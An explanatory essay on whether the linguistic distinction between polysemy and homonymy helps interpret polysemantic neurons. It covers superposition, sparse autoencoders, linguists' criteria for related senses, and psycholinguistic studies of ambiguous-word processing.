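# Does the linguistic distinction between polysemy and homonymy clarify polysemantic neurons?

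## Ambiguous words and neurons that respond to several concepts

Polysemy and homonymy are two ways a word can have more than one meaning. A polysemous word has related senses, such as the *mouth* of a person and the *mouth* of a river. A homonym has unrelated meanings that share a form by accident, such as the *bat* that flies and the *bat* that hits a baseball. Many neurons, the basic units of a neural network, respond to several concepts, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Whether the distinction between related and accidental meanings also applies to neurons is an open question, and the answer affects how well anyone can interpret a network's internal state.

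### Related senses and accidental ones

*Polysemy and Philosophy* (Liu, 2025) takes a common definition of polysemy from Falkum and Vicente: "a single word form is associated with two or several related senses". The word form is the spelling or token apart from its meaning, and a sense is one of its meanings. In homonymy, the senses are unrelated. Nearly all the difficulty is in deciding whether senses are related, because word histories, dictionaries and speakers' intuitions sometimes disagree about a given word. Still, clear cases like *mouth* for polysemy and *bat* for homonymy are enough to show the distinction.

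A word can apply to different kinds of things without being ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "is an uncle", which has one meaning but is true of both a mother's brother and a father's brother. Similarly, a neuron that is active for both spaniels and terriers may correspond to the single concept *dog*.

### What it means for a neuron to respond

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights set during training, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation. (Neurons in current language models combine two such sums, but the output is still one number.) In a language model, every neuron produces a new activation at every token (a word or a piece of one). The neuron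 then adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to a running state that later layers use as input.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a reusable piece of information that one can recognise across contexts, whether or not people have a name for it. In their example, a neuron corresponds to the concept blue if its activation is large at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and if changing the activation by hand pushes the model's output towards or away from blue things. They call a neuron polysemantic if its activation is large for two distinct concepts and interventions on it affect the behaviour associated with both.

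Much of the older work examined only what makes a neuron fire, which can miss the neuron's effect on the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the language model Llama 3.1 that adds the token "John" to the output in two unrelated settings, a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. The neuron appears to combine unrelated concepts when judged by its inputs, even though it contributes the same name to the output in both settings.

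Image models supply plainer examples. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two from an earlier study of ResNet50, an image classifier. One neuron was highly active for lipstick and for wild boars, and another for clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Clock faces and combination locks are both round dials with marks around the edge, so they plausibly share something that an image model would pick up, but the birds have no obvious connection to either. A single neuron may well respond both to related concepts and to another grouped with them by accident.

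### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Single neurons are often hard to interpret, so many researchers study combinations of them. The activations in a layer form a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. From here on, "feature" means a direction in that space that represents one property of the input.

A toy layer with two neurons can represent three features by giving each a direction. Tennis has the direction (1, 0), so text about tennis activates the first neuron at 1 and leaves the second at 0. Invoices have the direction (0, 1). The layer has no third neuron for volcanoes, so their direction is (0.7, 0.7), and text about them activates both neurons at 0.7. The first neuron responds to tennis and volcanoes, and the second to invoices and volcanoes, so both are polysemantic.

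The features can be told apart as long as each text covers only one topic. A feature's reading is the sum of the two activations, each multiplied by the corresponding number in the feature's direction. Text about volcanoes gives a reading of about 1 for volcanoes and 0.7 for each of the others, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out the right one. The same threshold works for text about tennis, which gives 1 for tennis, 0.7 for volcanoes and 0 for invoices. But an invoice from a tennis club produces the activations (1, 1), which give a volcano reading of 1.4 even though the text isn't about volcanoes.

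This arrangement, in which a layer has more features than dimensions and their directions overlap, is called superposition. When one active feature affects the reading of another, the effect is called interference. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for a very large number of directions that overlap only slightly. Most features are also absent from most text, so collisions like the one in the tennis club example can be rare.

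A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that researchers train to recover such directions. It takes the activations *h*, computes a longer list of coefficients *z*, most of them zero, and rebuilds *h* as a sum of learned directions weighted by those coefficients. In the standard version, training minimises

‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁,

where the columns of *D* are the learned directions, the first term is the error of the rebuilt activations, and the second is a penalty on the total size of the coefficients, with λ setting its weight. Each learned direction is an SAE feature. In the toy layer, the activations (0.7, 0.7) could come from volcanoes at strength 1, or from tennis and invoices at 0.7 each. The coefficients add up to 1 in one case and 1.4 in the other, so the penalty favours volcanoes, correctly. For the tennis club's invoice it favours volcanoes again (1.4 against 2) and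 gets the answer wrong. An SAE can therefore untangle a good deal, but its features are estimates, and they can be polysemantic in their turn. What follows often applies to neurons and SAE features alike, and "unit" will cover both.

Polysemanticity is the observation that a neuron responds to several concepts, and superposition is one explanation of it, though many people in the field conflate the two. If a layer holds more features than it has neurons, some neurons must take part in more than one feature, but this can also happen when the layer has enough neurons for all its features. If the toy layer has only two features, tennis at (0.8, 0.6) and invoices at (−0.6, 0.8), their directions are at right angles and don't overlap, and two neurons are enough to represent both. Yet the second neuron is active at 0.6 for tennis and 0.8 for invoices. Barez and colleagues therefore still treat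 superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and they cite a result by Lecomte and colleagues that polysemantic neurons can arise even where features do not outnumber neurons.

### A mismatch of names

Despite the name, most definitions of polysemantic neurons make them more like homonyms than polysemous words. Anthropic (2023) called neurons polysemantic because "they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs", and *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) likewise refers to "multiple, seemingly unrelated concepts". A linguist would call a word with unrelated meanings a homonym. AISafety.info's introductory article *What are polysemantic neurons* explicitly treats the combination as accidental, saying that a well-known neuron that responds to cats and to the fronts of cars "just happened to get two unrelated features attached to it".

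Usage varies, however. The formal definition that Barez and colleagues give requires only two *distinct* concepts, so it includes related ones, although in the surrounding text they describe concepts that appear unrelated to humans. Ait Hou and Hwa use "polysemy" for any word form with several senses, including unrelated ones, and their leading example is *bank*, which Liu classifies as homonymy.

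Calling a neuron polysemantic usually means that somebody looked at what activates it and could not see the connection, so the label doesn't establish whether the concepts are related. Separate terms would be better for the two possibilities. Sharing is related when one unit responds to several concepts because they have something in common, as the senses of *mouth* do, and accidental when the concepts have nothing relevant in common, as with the two kinds of *bat*.

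A contributor to an online forum went further and argued that polysemanticity is a misnomer. The writer had looked through neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, and rarely found unrelated mixtures. Most neurons seemed to have a theme, though an abstract one, such as closing remarks in sales emails or contemporary fears with a science-fiction flavour (conspiracy theories about 5G, for example). The least unified neuron was active for erotic stories and cooking instructions, but the writer saw sensual pleasure and the word "cream" as common to both. The writer compared neurons to a palette of primary ideas that the model mixes into more specific ones, and suggested "compositional" as a better word for them.

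This is one person's exploration, without a count or a control, and a reader who looks for a theme can nearly always find one. The proposed word also applies to a different question. Building the Golden Gate Bridge out of *bridge*, *orange* and *San Francisco* explains why a model needs many neurons for one concept, but not why one neuron should have two triggers. The post does make a good argument that ambiguity is relative to a language. Speakers of a language with unrelated words for a gate that people walk through and a gate that cars drive through might find the English word *gate* ambiguous, though English speakers see a single idea.

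### The analogy, part by part

The unit corresponds to the word form, and a strong activation is like an occurrence of the word, which turns up in many situations and looks the same each time. But activations come in degrees, whereas a word either occurs or does not. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) describes a neuron whose strong activations are about the Titanic and whose weak ones extend to voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period. How many "senses" this neuron has depends on how weak an activation one counts.

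In this analogy, concepts correspond to senses. This can mislead in a language model because the inputs are themselves words. Ait Hou and Hwa point out that a neuron active in sentences about lenders and in sentences about riversides may be responding to the word form *bank* in both, whatever the word means there. Such a neuron has one trigger, a string of letters that is ambiguous in English, even though finance and geography appear to share the neuron by accident.

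A neuron's context is whatever else is active at the same moment. A reader who meets *bank* next to *loan* knows which bank it is, and later layers similarly receive a neuron's contribution together with those of all the other neurons. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a model must keep at each token for its prediction error to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. The number ranged from about 14,000 in the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models to about 286,000 in the largest, far more than the number of words in a sentence. An activation that is ambiguous on its own might be clear in combination with so many others, and a person who inspects one neuron at a time lacks that context.

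The analogy is weakest when it comes to speakers. Words have speakers who use them, keep their senses alive and can say whether two senses feel related. Neurons have no speakers, but two candidates could fill that role. The first is the later part of the network, which uses the neuron's activation. It can't be asked whether two concepts are related, but researchers can measure whether it treats them alike. The second is the researcher who labels the neuron, who can give an opinion but judges from outside the network. For example, entropy rises both when a gas warms up and when two different gases mix. If a feature tracked entropy, a researcher who had never studied thermodynamics would record warming and mixing as unrelated triggers and call the feature polysemantic.

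### What remains to be settled

It is unclear whether the distinction is well defined for neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, observe that a neuron's label can depend on what one counts as a single concept, and that responses which look unrelated may turn out to share a regularity once the computation behind them is better understood. Relatedness can be tested if it shows up in how the network uses the activation, but if it is only a judgment made by the person labelling the neuron, the linguistic distinction adds little besides vocabulary.

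Preliminary audits of one language model, Qwen3-32B, offer some evidence about which kind of sharing is more common, if this can be tested. Cammarata treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as separate "poles", and estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main function, about 7 per cent have two related ones, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. The superposition account would lead us to expect far more sharing between unrelated concepts. Even Tigges and colleagues, who work with Cammarata at the interpretability company Goodfire, accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

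The distinction matters for monitoring, because developers would like to raise an alarm whenever a unit that stands for, say, instructions for making a weapon becomes active. If the unit also responds to related concepts, false alarms should come from neighbouring topics such as hunting or military history, where a reviewer might expect them, but if the sharing is accidental, they could come from any topic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

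## How linguists separate related senses from accidental homonyms

Linguists use five main criteria to tell related senses from accidental homonyms: the word's history, whether speakers judge the senses to be related, whether a single use of the word can carry both senses, whether other words in the language have the same pair of senses, and whether words in other languages do. Each criterion works well for some words but fails for others.

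### Two routes to a new sense

A word usually gains a related sense through metaphor or metonymy. In metaphor, speakers extend a word to something that resembles what it already names. The mouth of a river, for example, is an opening like the mouth of a face. In metonymy, they extend it to something connected with what it already names. *Polysemy*, a survey of the field by Haber and Poesio (2024), gives the example of *school*, which can mean a building, the administration that runs it or the team that plays in its name. The building and the team belong to the same institution, though they don't resemble each other.

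Two concepts can therefore be related without being alike. A researcher who checks only whether a neuron's triggers resemble each other could mistake a metonymic link for a coincidence.

### History

The distinction was originally historical, as Tjuka, Forkel and colleagues explain in *Advancing the Database of Cross-Linguistic Colexifications with New Workflows and Data* (2025). Polysemy results when a word's meaning changes, and homonymy when two words that used to sound different come to sound the same. By this criterion, the *ear* on a head and the *ear* of a cereal plant are homonyms because they started out as separate words.

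It isn't clear how far back to trace a word's history. The financial *bank* comes from Italian *banco*, a moneylender's bench, while the *bank* of a river probably reached English from a Scandinavian source. That makes them homonyms, which is how Liu classifies them. But Italian had borrowed *banco* from a Germanic language, and the Germanic words behind the two banks were related, so anyone who goes back that far could call *bank* polysemous. For many words, especially in languages without long written records, nobody knows the history well enough to apply the etymological criterion.

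Senses with a common origin can also come to seem unrelated. A *check* in chess, a bank *check* and a *check* for errors all come from the game of chess, but few speakers would guess this. *How concepts and conventions structure the lexicon* (Srinivasan and Rabagliati, 2015) gives the example of *iron*. People once pressed clothes with flat pieces of iron, and the name stayed in use for appliances that may contain no iron. As Tjuka and colleagues point out, word history plays no major role in speakers' minds.

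### Speakers' judgements

Linguists can instead ask speakers whether two senses seem related. Most would say yes for *mouth* and no for *bat*. For other words, speakers may invent a connection. The *ear* of corn and the *ear* on a head are two words with separate histories, but a speaker can link them by picturing the corn sticking out from its stalk as an ear sticks out from a head. Linguists call an invented link like this a folk etymology.

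The way researchers ask the question also affects the answer. Haber and Poesio compare two sets of ratings. Trott and Bergen asked 77 people to rate how related a word's uses were in pairs of sentences, on a five-point scale. The median rating was 4 when the sense stayed the same, 2 for different senses of polysemous words and 0 for homonyms. Haber collected ratings of similarity from 0 to 1, and the corresponding averages were 0.89, 0.73 and 0.17.

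Different senses of a polysemous word therefore scored midway in one study and close to identical in the other, while homonyms scored lowest in both. Haber and Poesio think word order may explain the difference. Trott and Bergen usually put the clarifying word first, as in "fruit bat", so readers could settle on a sense immediately. Haber's sentences started with the ambiguous word, as in "The newspaper got wet from the rain", which left the sense open for longer.

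### One use with two senses

The co-predication test combines two predicates that require different senses of the same noun in one sentence. "The newspaper fired its editor in chief and got wet from the rain" is fairly natural, although a company did the firing and a printed copy got wet. "The bat slept in the attic and was made of ash" sounds like a joke. Linguists call this clash zeugma and treat it as a sign that the senses are separate.

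Related senses can clash too. "Mary fed and enjoyed the lamb" sounds wrong, though the animal and its meat are related. The clash goes away if the sentence explains that Mary couldn't enjoy the lamb at dinner because she had fed it herself. "Judy's dissertation is thought provoking though yellowed with age" is doubtful, but adding "still" before "thought provoking" makes it acceptable. Order also matters, since people in Murphy's experiments preferred sentences that used the concrete sense before the abstract one.

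The test still works on average, but it separates polysemous words from homonyms less clearly than direct ratings do. People in Haber's study gave such sentences an average acceptability of 0.64 for polysemous words and 0.41 for homonyms, a difference of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for rated similarity. Natural examples are also scarce. Ježek and Vieu searched a collection of Italian texts for phrases that combined the physical and informational senses of a noun. Even for the best candidates, the words for *letter*, *newspaper* and *document*, only about 2 per cent of the matching phrases combined both senses.

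### Patterns that repeat across words

*Chicken* can mean an animal or its meat, and so can *lamb* and *salmon*. The linguist Apresjan called this regular polysemy. Under Apresjan's 1974 definition, the polysemy of a word *A* with senses *a*₁ and *a*₂ is regular if at least one other word *B* has senses *b*₁ and *b*₂ that differ in exactly the same way. People also use a container's name for its contents ("she stirred the pot") and an artist's name for the artist's work ("a Picasso").

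An accident is unlikely to repeat, so finding the same pair of senses in different words is good evidence that the senses are related. But one matching word may not be enough. *Bat* and *cricket* both name an animal and something to do with sport, and nobody would consider that a rule of English. Several later writers require more than one matching word.

Speakers can also use some patterns to create new senses. Srinivasan and Rabagliati note that "he ate some seagull" sounds natural because English speakers can extend the animal-and-meat pattern to any animal. The pattern behind *glass* and *tin*, in which an object is named after its material, is much less flexible. For example, "He bought a plastic" sounds odd.

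A word may be polysemous even if its senses fit no wider pattern. Bottle caps, pen caps and baseball caps all cover the top of something, but no other English words have a matching set of senses. Metaphors are more likely than metonymies to be one-offs like this, though some do form patterns, such as the *leg*, *arm* and *back* of a chair. A repeated pattern is therefore much stronger evidence that senses are related than the lack of one is that they are accidental homonyms.

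### Recurrence across languages

The same reasoning applies across languages. Two concepts might share a word by chance in one language, but they are unlikely to do so independently in many. Linguists use the term *colexification* for any case in which one word form expresses two concepts, whether or not they are related, so that they can study these patterns without classifying every word in advance. The *Database of Cross-Linguistic Colexifications* (CLICS) now covers 3,447 language varieties.

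An early, smaller version of the database shows how the criterion works. *An Interactive Visualization of Crosslinguistic Colexification Patterns* (Mayer, List and colleagues, 2014) reports that *silver* and *money* share a word in 33 languages from 15 families. *Arm* and *poor* share one by accident in German, Dutch and Yiddish, which are close relatives and so hardly independent cases.

*Inference of Partial Colexifications from Multilingual Wordlists* (2023) recommends looking for pairs of concepts that share a word in several language families, since a pattern that recurs within one family may reflect a widespread homonym. *Investigating Lexical Change through Cross-Linguistic Colexification Patterns* (2025) uses a weaker filter, keeping pairs that share a word in at least five languages of the same family. This filter would exclude a coincidence found only in German, Dutch and Yiddish,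 but not one that five languages had inherited from a common ancestor.

Srinivasan and Rabagliati tested whole patterns instead of single pairs of concepts. They chose 27 patterns found in English, questioned 29 speakers of 14 other languages, and checked bilingual dictionaries. They left one pattern out of the count because two languages lacked data for it. Of the remaining 390 combinations of pattern and language, including English, only 23, or 6 per cent, lacked evidence. The pattern in "milk the cow", where the name of a substance becomes a verb for removing it, was missing most often, apparently from six languages.

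The standard for counting a pattern as present was low: one word was enough. All the participants also spoke English, which might have made English-like uses sound more natural to them. Even so, the result would be hard to explain if languages combined senses at random.

The individual senses varied across languages much more than the patterns did. English speakers call a drinking vessel a *glass*, but not a window or a mirror. One participant noted that the Russian word for rubber can mean a car tyre. Srinivasan and Rabagliati conclude that speakers learn senses as conventions but find some relations easier to learn than others, so the same patterns develop in many languages. If so, a pair of senses found in only one language could still be related.

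Youn, Sutton and colleagues (2015), in *On the universal structure of human lexical semantics*, started from 22 basic concepts, such as sun, water and mountain. They looked up the words for each in 81 languages, then translated those words back to see what else they meant. A Lakhota word for the sun also means the moon, and in !Xóõ, a language of southern Africa, the sun shares a word with thirst. The more often two concepts shared a word, the closer the researchers considered them.

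The links formed three sparsely connected clusters. One contained concepts related to water, another contained stone and mountains, and a looser third joined earth and sky with fire, wind and periods of time. Youn and colleagues grouped the languages by geography, climate and literary tradition, and found that the groups differed no more than random samples of languages would. In every group, sea and salt were closer to each other than either was to the sun.

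This is good evidence that the tendency to join certain concepts doesn't depend on one culture or environment, at least for the natural objects in the study. But the method treats every shared word as polysemy, so it would count an occasional homonym as a link. It works because accidental homonyms are unlikely to link the same two concepts repeatedly, but it can't determine whether any particular word is polysemous or homonymous.

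### How common each kind is

Words with related senses are far more common than accidental homonyms. Haber and Poesio cite an estimate by Dautriche that about 4 per cent of English words have several unrelated meanings, and one by Durkin and Manning that 40 per cent of frequent English words are polysemous. Others, including Zipf, estimate that close to 100 per cent of content words (nouns, verbs and the like) are polysemous.

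These figures aren't directly comparable, because frequent words tend to have more senses than rare ones. Polysemy estimates also depend on how finely one divides senses. Gilliver listed 645 meanings of *run* while revising the *Oxford English Dictionary*, but someone who merged senses as similar as running from the police and running in the park would get a much lower number.

A word can also be both homonymous and polysemous. The financial sense of *bank* is unrelated to the river sense, but it can refer to either a company or the building the company occupies, and those two senses are related. Haber and Poesio therefore apply the labels to pairs of senses rather than whole words. The same approach suits neurons, since a neuron that responds to five concepts has ten pairs of concepts, and some pairs may be related while others are not.

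### Doubts about senses

All five criteria assume that a word has a definite set of senses to compare. Some of the strongest doubts about this come from people who write dictionaries. Hanks had written and edited definitions for more than 30 years when he published *Do Word Meanings Exist?* (2000). The computational linguist Kilgarriff took the title of his well-known paper, *I don't believe in word senses*, from a remark the lexicographer Sue Atkins made at a workshop in 1994.

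Kilgarriff argues that the basic facts are individual uses of a word. People sort these uses into groups called senses, but the right grouping depends on its purpose, and without a purpose there are no senses. One sign of this is that dictionaries very often divide the same word differently, as Kilgarriff discusses in *What is word sense disambiguation good for?*

If Kilgarriff is right, nobody can count the senses of a word, or the concepts of a neuron, without first deciding what the count is for. Once someone has chosen a purpose, the count can have a definite answer. For example, a developer who wants an alarm for weapon-making instructions has already decided that hunting stories belong in a different group.

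Ruhl's theory of monosemy holds that most words that look polysemous have one general meaning, and that context supplies the rest. *Glass* would mean a material that can form solid objects, and "He poured water into the glass" would make clear that the object is a drinking vessel. Similarly, the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that *keep* has one meaning and that only the contexts differ. He was replying to the linguist Ray Jackendoff, who had argued that the verb must have several senses, given phrases like "keep the change" and "keep the crowd happy".

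The main problem is that a general meaning allows too much. Windows and mirrors are also solid objects made of glass, but English speakers don't call a window a *glass*, or an egg a *chicken*, despite the close connection. Speakers seem to have learned which extensions their language allows. *Semantic Polysemy and Psycholinguistics* (2021) defends the view that the senses are part of the language, and that a hearer works out which one the speaker selected rather than constructing a sense from context.

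Even if Ruhl is right, some words are still homonyms. A meaning general enough to cover both kinds of *bat* would be something like "object", which would cover most other nouns too. Monosemy therefore removes the distinction between one sense and several related ones, but not between related and accidental senses. Similarly, a neuron with several related triggers might have a single general function.

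### A scale with clear ends

Haber and Poesio conclude that relatedness is a matter of degree, ranging from senses that people treat as identical to senses as unrelated as those of a homonym. Measurements of usage also show gradual differences. *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) measures how widely a word's 20 nearest neighbours are spread in a space where words with similar uses lie close together. It reports an average spread of 0.21 for words with one sense, 0.24 for polysemous words and 0.28 for homonyms.

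Relatedness between senses is a matter of degree, but some cases are clear. The senses of *school* are related and those of *bat* are not, even if *ear* and *check* are harder to classify. The averages in Haber's ratings, 0.73 and 0.17, are also far apart, but they don't justify a cutoff between them because some individual pairs of senses fall in that range.

Linguistics can therefore offer the study of neurons a scale and several ways of placing a pair of concepts on it. The criteria are partly independent because they fail for different reasons. *Lamb* does badly on co-predication but fits a pattern found in many languages, while *cap* fits no pattern but has senses that most speakers would connect. Agreement among several criteria is therefore more reliable than any one of them alone. Criteria that rely on asking speakers don't transfer easily to neurons. Repetition looks more promising,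 because researchers can check whether other neurons, or separately trained networks, combine the same concepts.

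## How people process the two kinds of ambiguous word

Response times are less subjective than speakers' judgements of relatedness. People tend to recognise words with many related senses slightly faster than other words, and words with unrelated meanings slightly slower, even when they aren't asked about meaning. But both effects vary with the task, and psychologists disagree about what they imply for how people store words.

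### Recognising a word

In a lexical decision task, participants see a string of letters and press a button to show whether it is a word. From 1970 onwards, several studies found that people responded faster to ambiguous words than to unambiguous ones. Rodd, Gaskell and Marslen-Wilson (2002), in *Making Sense of Semantic Ambiguity*, showed that these studies had not separated two opposite effects. People responded faster to words with many related senses but slower to words with several unrelated meanings.

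The same researchers had described two such experiments in *The Advantages and Disadvantages of Semantic Ambiguity* (2000). They treated a word as having several meanings if a dictionary gave it more than one entry, and counted the senses listed under its entries. This gave them four groups of 32 words. *Pupil* has several meanings but few senses, *slip* has several meanings and many senses, *cage* has one meaning and few senses, and *mask* has one meaning and many senses. The groups were similar in frequency, length, concreteness and familiarity. The nonwords, such as *brane*, sounded like real words because earlier work had found stronger effects of ambiguity with nonwords of this kind.

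The 23 participants in the analysis were faster and more accurate on words with many senses. They were slower on words with several meanings, but that difference was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, 22 students listened to words instead of reading them, and both effects were significant.

Rodd and colleagues also re-examined the words from three of the earlier studies. In all three, the "ambiguous" words had more senses than the words they were compared with, but in only one did they have more unrelated meanings. Psychologists had spent years trying to explain why homonymy helps people recognise words, when the advantage came from polysemy. Researchers who average over all polysemantic neurons could similarly attribute an effect to the wrong kind of neuron.

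Cevoli, Watkins and Rastle (2020), in *What is semantic diversity and why does it facilitate visual word recognition?*, later checked these results by looking up the words from earlier experiments in two large collections of lexical decision times, the British Lexicon Project (78 people, 28,730 words) and the English Lexicon Project (444 people, 40,481 words). Among the words that Rodd's team had sorted into four groups, people responded faster to those with many senses than to those with few, by 15 milliseconds in the British data and 16 in the English data. They responded 8 milliseconds slower to words with several meanings than to words with one in both collections, but this difference was not significant.

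The slowdown from unrelated meanings was significant in both collections for a different set of words, from the first of the three experiments that Rodd's group published in 2002. It was not significant for a third set, taken from a study by Armstrong and Plaut, although the polysemous words in that set showed an advantage. The advantage for related senses therefore appeared in all three sets, but the slowdown was significant in only one. There may still be a slowdown in the other two, because a difference of 8 milliseconds is hard to detect when each response takes around 600, and in the British data it only narrowly missed significance.

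### One broad attractor or two separate ones

People recognise *bark* (of a dog or a tree) slowly and *twist* quickly, although both words have several uses. *Modelling the effects of semantic ambiguity in word recognition* (2004) explains both effects with a single neural network. *For Better or Worse* (Rodd, Gaskell and Marslen-Wilson, 2001) describes in detail how an earlier version of the network works.

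The network has 300 simple artificial neurons, each connected to all the others. A word's spelling is a pattern of activity over 100 of them, and its meaning is a pattern over the other 200. During training, the researchers present a spelling together with its meaning and change the strength of the connection from neuron *i* to neuron *j* by

Δ*w*ᵢⱼ = *x*ᵢ(*x*ⱼ − Σₖ *w*ₖⱼ*x*ₖ) / 3*n*,

where *x* is a neuron's activation and *n* is the number of neurons. The part in brackets is the difference between the activation that neuron *j* should have and the input it currently gets from the others. Training therefore stops changing a connection once the network predicts neuron *j* correctly.

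To test a word, the researchers present its spelling and set the meaning neurons at random. They then update these neurons one at a time, switching each on if its total input is positive and off otherwise, until none of them changes. The resulting stable pattern is called an attractor, and the starting points that lead to it form its basin.

The spelling *bark* leads to two unrelated patterns, so there are two attractors in separate basins. The network starts from an unstable blend of the two and takes time to move towards one or the other. Some versions of the network found a correct meaning for more than 90 per cent of ambiguous words, and in all of these, unambiguous words settled 11 to 41 per cent faster.

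Related senses were harder to model. Making a homonym's two meanings more similar reduces the competition between them, but at most this lets the word settle as fast as an unambiguous one. Rodd and colleagues therefore tried treating senses as variations on a core meaning. Each time the network was given a word with many senses, they flipped a few of its meaning neurons at random. These words then settled more slowly than unambiguous ones, whereas people process them faster.

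In the next version, a complete meaning used only 20 of the 200 meaning neurons. Each presentation of a word with many senses left out a few of those 20 but never added others. For example, *twist* can lose its association with pain when somebody twists the truth, but it never gains the feature "has legs". After one round of updates, words with many senses had switched on an average of 16 meaning neurons, compared with 12 for unambiguous words. Patterns the network had never seen rarely switched on more than 10. If people answer "yes, it's a word" as soon as enough of a meaning is active, they should answer faster for words like *twist* than for unambiguous words.

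Words with many senses have an advantage because varied training gives them broad, shallow basins, which the network enters quickly from many starting points, while words with few senses have deep, narrow ones. But the advantage appeared with only one of the two ways of representing senses, which the researchers chose because it seemed more realistic. The simulations therefore show that one mechanism could produce both effects, but not that people use it. "Related" also has a narrower meaning in the simulations than in everyday use, because the senses that helped were different selections from one shared set of features.

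### Tasks that require the meaning

People can often make a lexical decision from a general sense of familiarity, but to decide whether *vampire* and *bat* are related, they have to work out what *bat* means. In the network, words with many senses had lost their advantage by the time the meaning was complete. They took 435 updates to settle, compared with 407 for unambiguous words, possibly because several stable patterns within the broad basin were still competing. This delay is partly due to an assumption that words with many senses have no more features in total than other words. Rodd and colleagues think the assumption is probably wrong, and that the advantage would last longer without it.

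Jager, Green and Cleland describe the resulting prediction that people's advantage for polysemy should disappear or reverse if they have to sort words into categories by meaning. Armstrong and Plaut (2016) argue in *Disparate semantic ambiguity effects from semantic processing dynamics* that time is the main factor. In their account, related senses support each other early in processing, and unrelated meanings compete later. A quick task should therefore show an advantage for polysemy, and a slow one a disadvantage for homonymy.

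They tested this by giving all participants the same lexical decision task but showing some of them nonwords that looked more like words, or letters that were harder to make out. As responses slowed down, the effects generally shifted in the predicted direction, though not in every condition. Polysemous words usually had an advantage when the task was easy, while homonyms had a disadvantage only in some of the harder conditions.

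In *Semantic Ambiguity Effects*, Medeiros and Armstrong (2017) then tried five ways of slowing people's responses to Spanish words, with 42 participants in each experiment. Homonyms slowed responses by about 24 milliseconds in an experiment that compared reading with listening, and by 34 in one that added noise to recorded words. The delay was 29 milliseconds longer with slowed-down recordings than with speeded-up ones. Polysemous words had a clear advantage in only one experiment, where it was about 20 milliseconds in the easy condition. Several other results were in the expected direction, but Medeiros and Armstrong counted anything up to *p* = 0.15 as a trend, which is generous. The Spanish data support a homonymy disadvantage that can grow as people take longer, but offer much less support for an early polysemy advantage.

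Another explanation is that the conflict arises when people choose an answer. The flying *bat* is related to *vampire* and the wooden one isn't, so one meaning favours "yes" and the other "no". For *sandwich* and *bat*, both meanings favour "no", so there should be no delay. Pexman and colleagues found this pattern with homonyms, which slowed people down on related pairs but not on unrelated ones.

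Electrical recordings from the scalp instead support the idea that a word's meanings compete. About 400 milliseconds after a word appears, the voltage dips. This dip, called the N400, is usually larger when the word's meaning is harder to retrieve or to fit into its context. In *Disambiguating the ambiguity disadvantage effect*, Maciejewski and Klepousniotou (2020) found that the difficulty caused by ambiguity showed up in the N400 to the ambiguous word itself, while people were still activating its meaning, and not in the later choice of a response.

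In *Opposing Effects of Semantic Diversity in Lexical and Semantic Relatedness Decisions*, Hoffman and Woollams (2015) compared words that occur in many different contexts, such as *chance*, with words that occur in a narrow range, such as *spinach*. People were 12 milliseconds faster with the first kind in lexical decision, but slower with them when judging whether two words were related. They were slower even when the words were unrelated, which a conflict between "yes" and "no" responses can't explain.

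It is doubtful whether this result is about polysemy, though. Cevoli and colleagues showed that the same measure of contextual variety doesn't distinguish polysemous words, homonyms and unambiguous words. When they labelled passages containing *calf* by whether the word meant an animal or a part of the leg, they found that the method behind the measure had mostly picked up topics and types of text, and had not grouped the passages by meaning. *Chance* may be easy to recognise simply because people encounter it whatever they read.

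Comparing bilinguals with people who speak only one language provides a better control. *Angel* means an insect's sting in Dutch, so it is effectively a homonym for someone who knows both Dutch and English. *Towards a distributed connectionist account of cognates and interlingual homographs* (Poort and Rodd, 2019) had 29 Dutch–English bilinguals and 30 people who spoke only English judge pairs such as *angel* and *heaven*. The bilinguals were 39 milliseconds slower on these words than on ordinary English ones. Those who spoke only English had no such delay, so the cause must be the Dutch meaning rather than anything else about the words.

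Words like *wolf*, which mean the same in both languages, usually give bilinguals an advantage in lexical decision, but they gave none here. In a second experiment, 101 bilinguals read some of the words in Dutch sentences about 15 minutes before the English task. Reading *wolf* in Dutch made them respond faster to it in English, while reading *angel*, which has a different meaning in Dutch, made them slower. Poort and Rodd conclude that bilinguals process the two kinds of shared word much as speakers of one language process polysemous words and homonyms.

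### Whether people store related senses separately

The broad attractor suggests that a polysemous word has something like a single entry in memory, from which readers use context to select a sense. Early support came from an eye-tracking experiment by Frazier and Rayner (1990), described in Shen and Li's *Processing and Representation of Ambiguous Words in Chinese Reading* (2016). Readers saw an ambiguous word and found out only later in the sentence that it had its less common meaning. They spent longer on the part that revealed this than they did with unambiguous words if the word was a homonym, but not if it was polysemous. Frazier and Rayner concluded that readers commit to one meaning of a homonym straight away, and have to go back if they chose wrongly, but at first retrieve only a general core meaning for a polysemous word.

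Other experiments suggest that people store related senses separately. Foraker and Murphy also tracked readers' eyes, using polysemous words in contexts that favoured one sense or neither. Readers had more difficulty when the sentence then used a different sense from the one the context had suggested. After a neutral context, they were faster if the sentence used the more common sense. A general core meaning shouldn't favour either sense, so readers seem to have committed early to one, as Frazier and Rayner had found only for homonyms. Klein and Murphy had reported similar findings.

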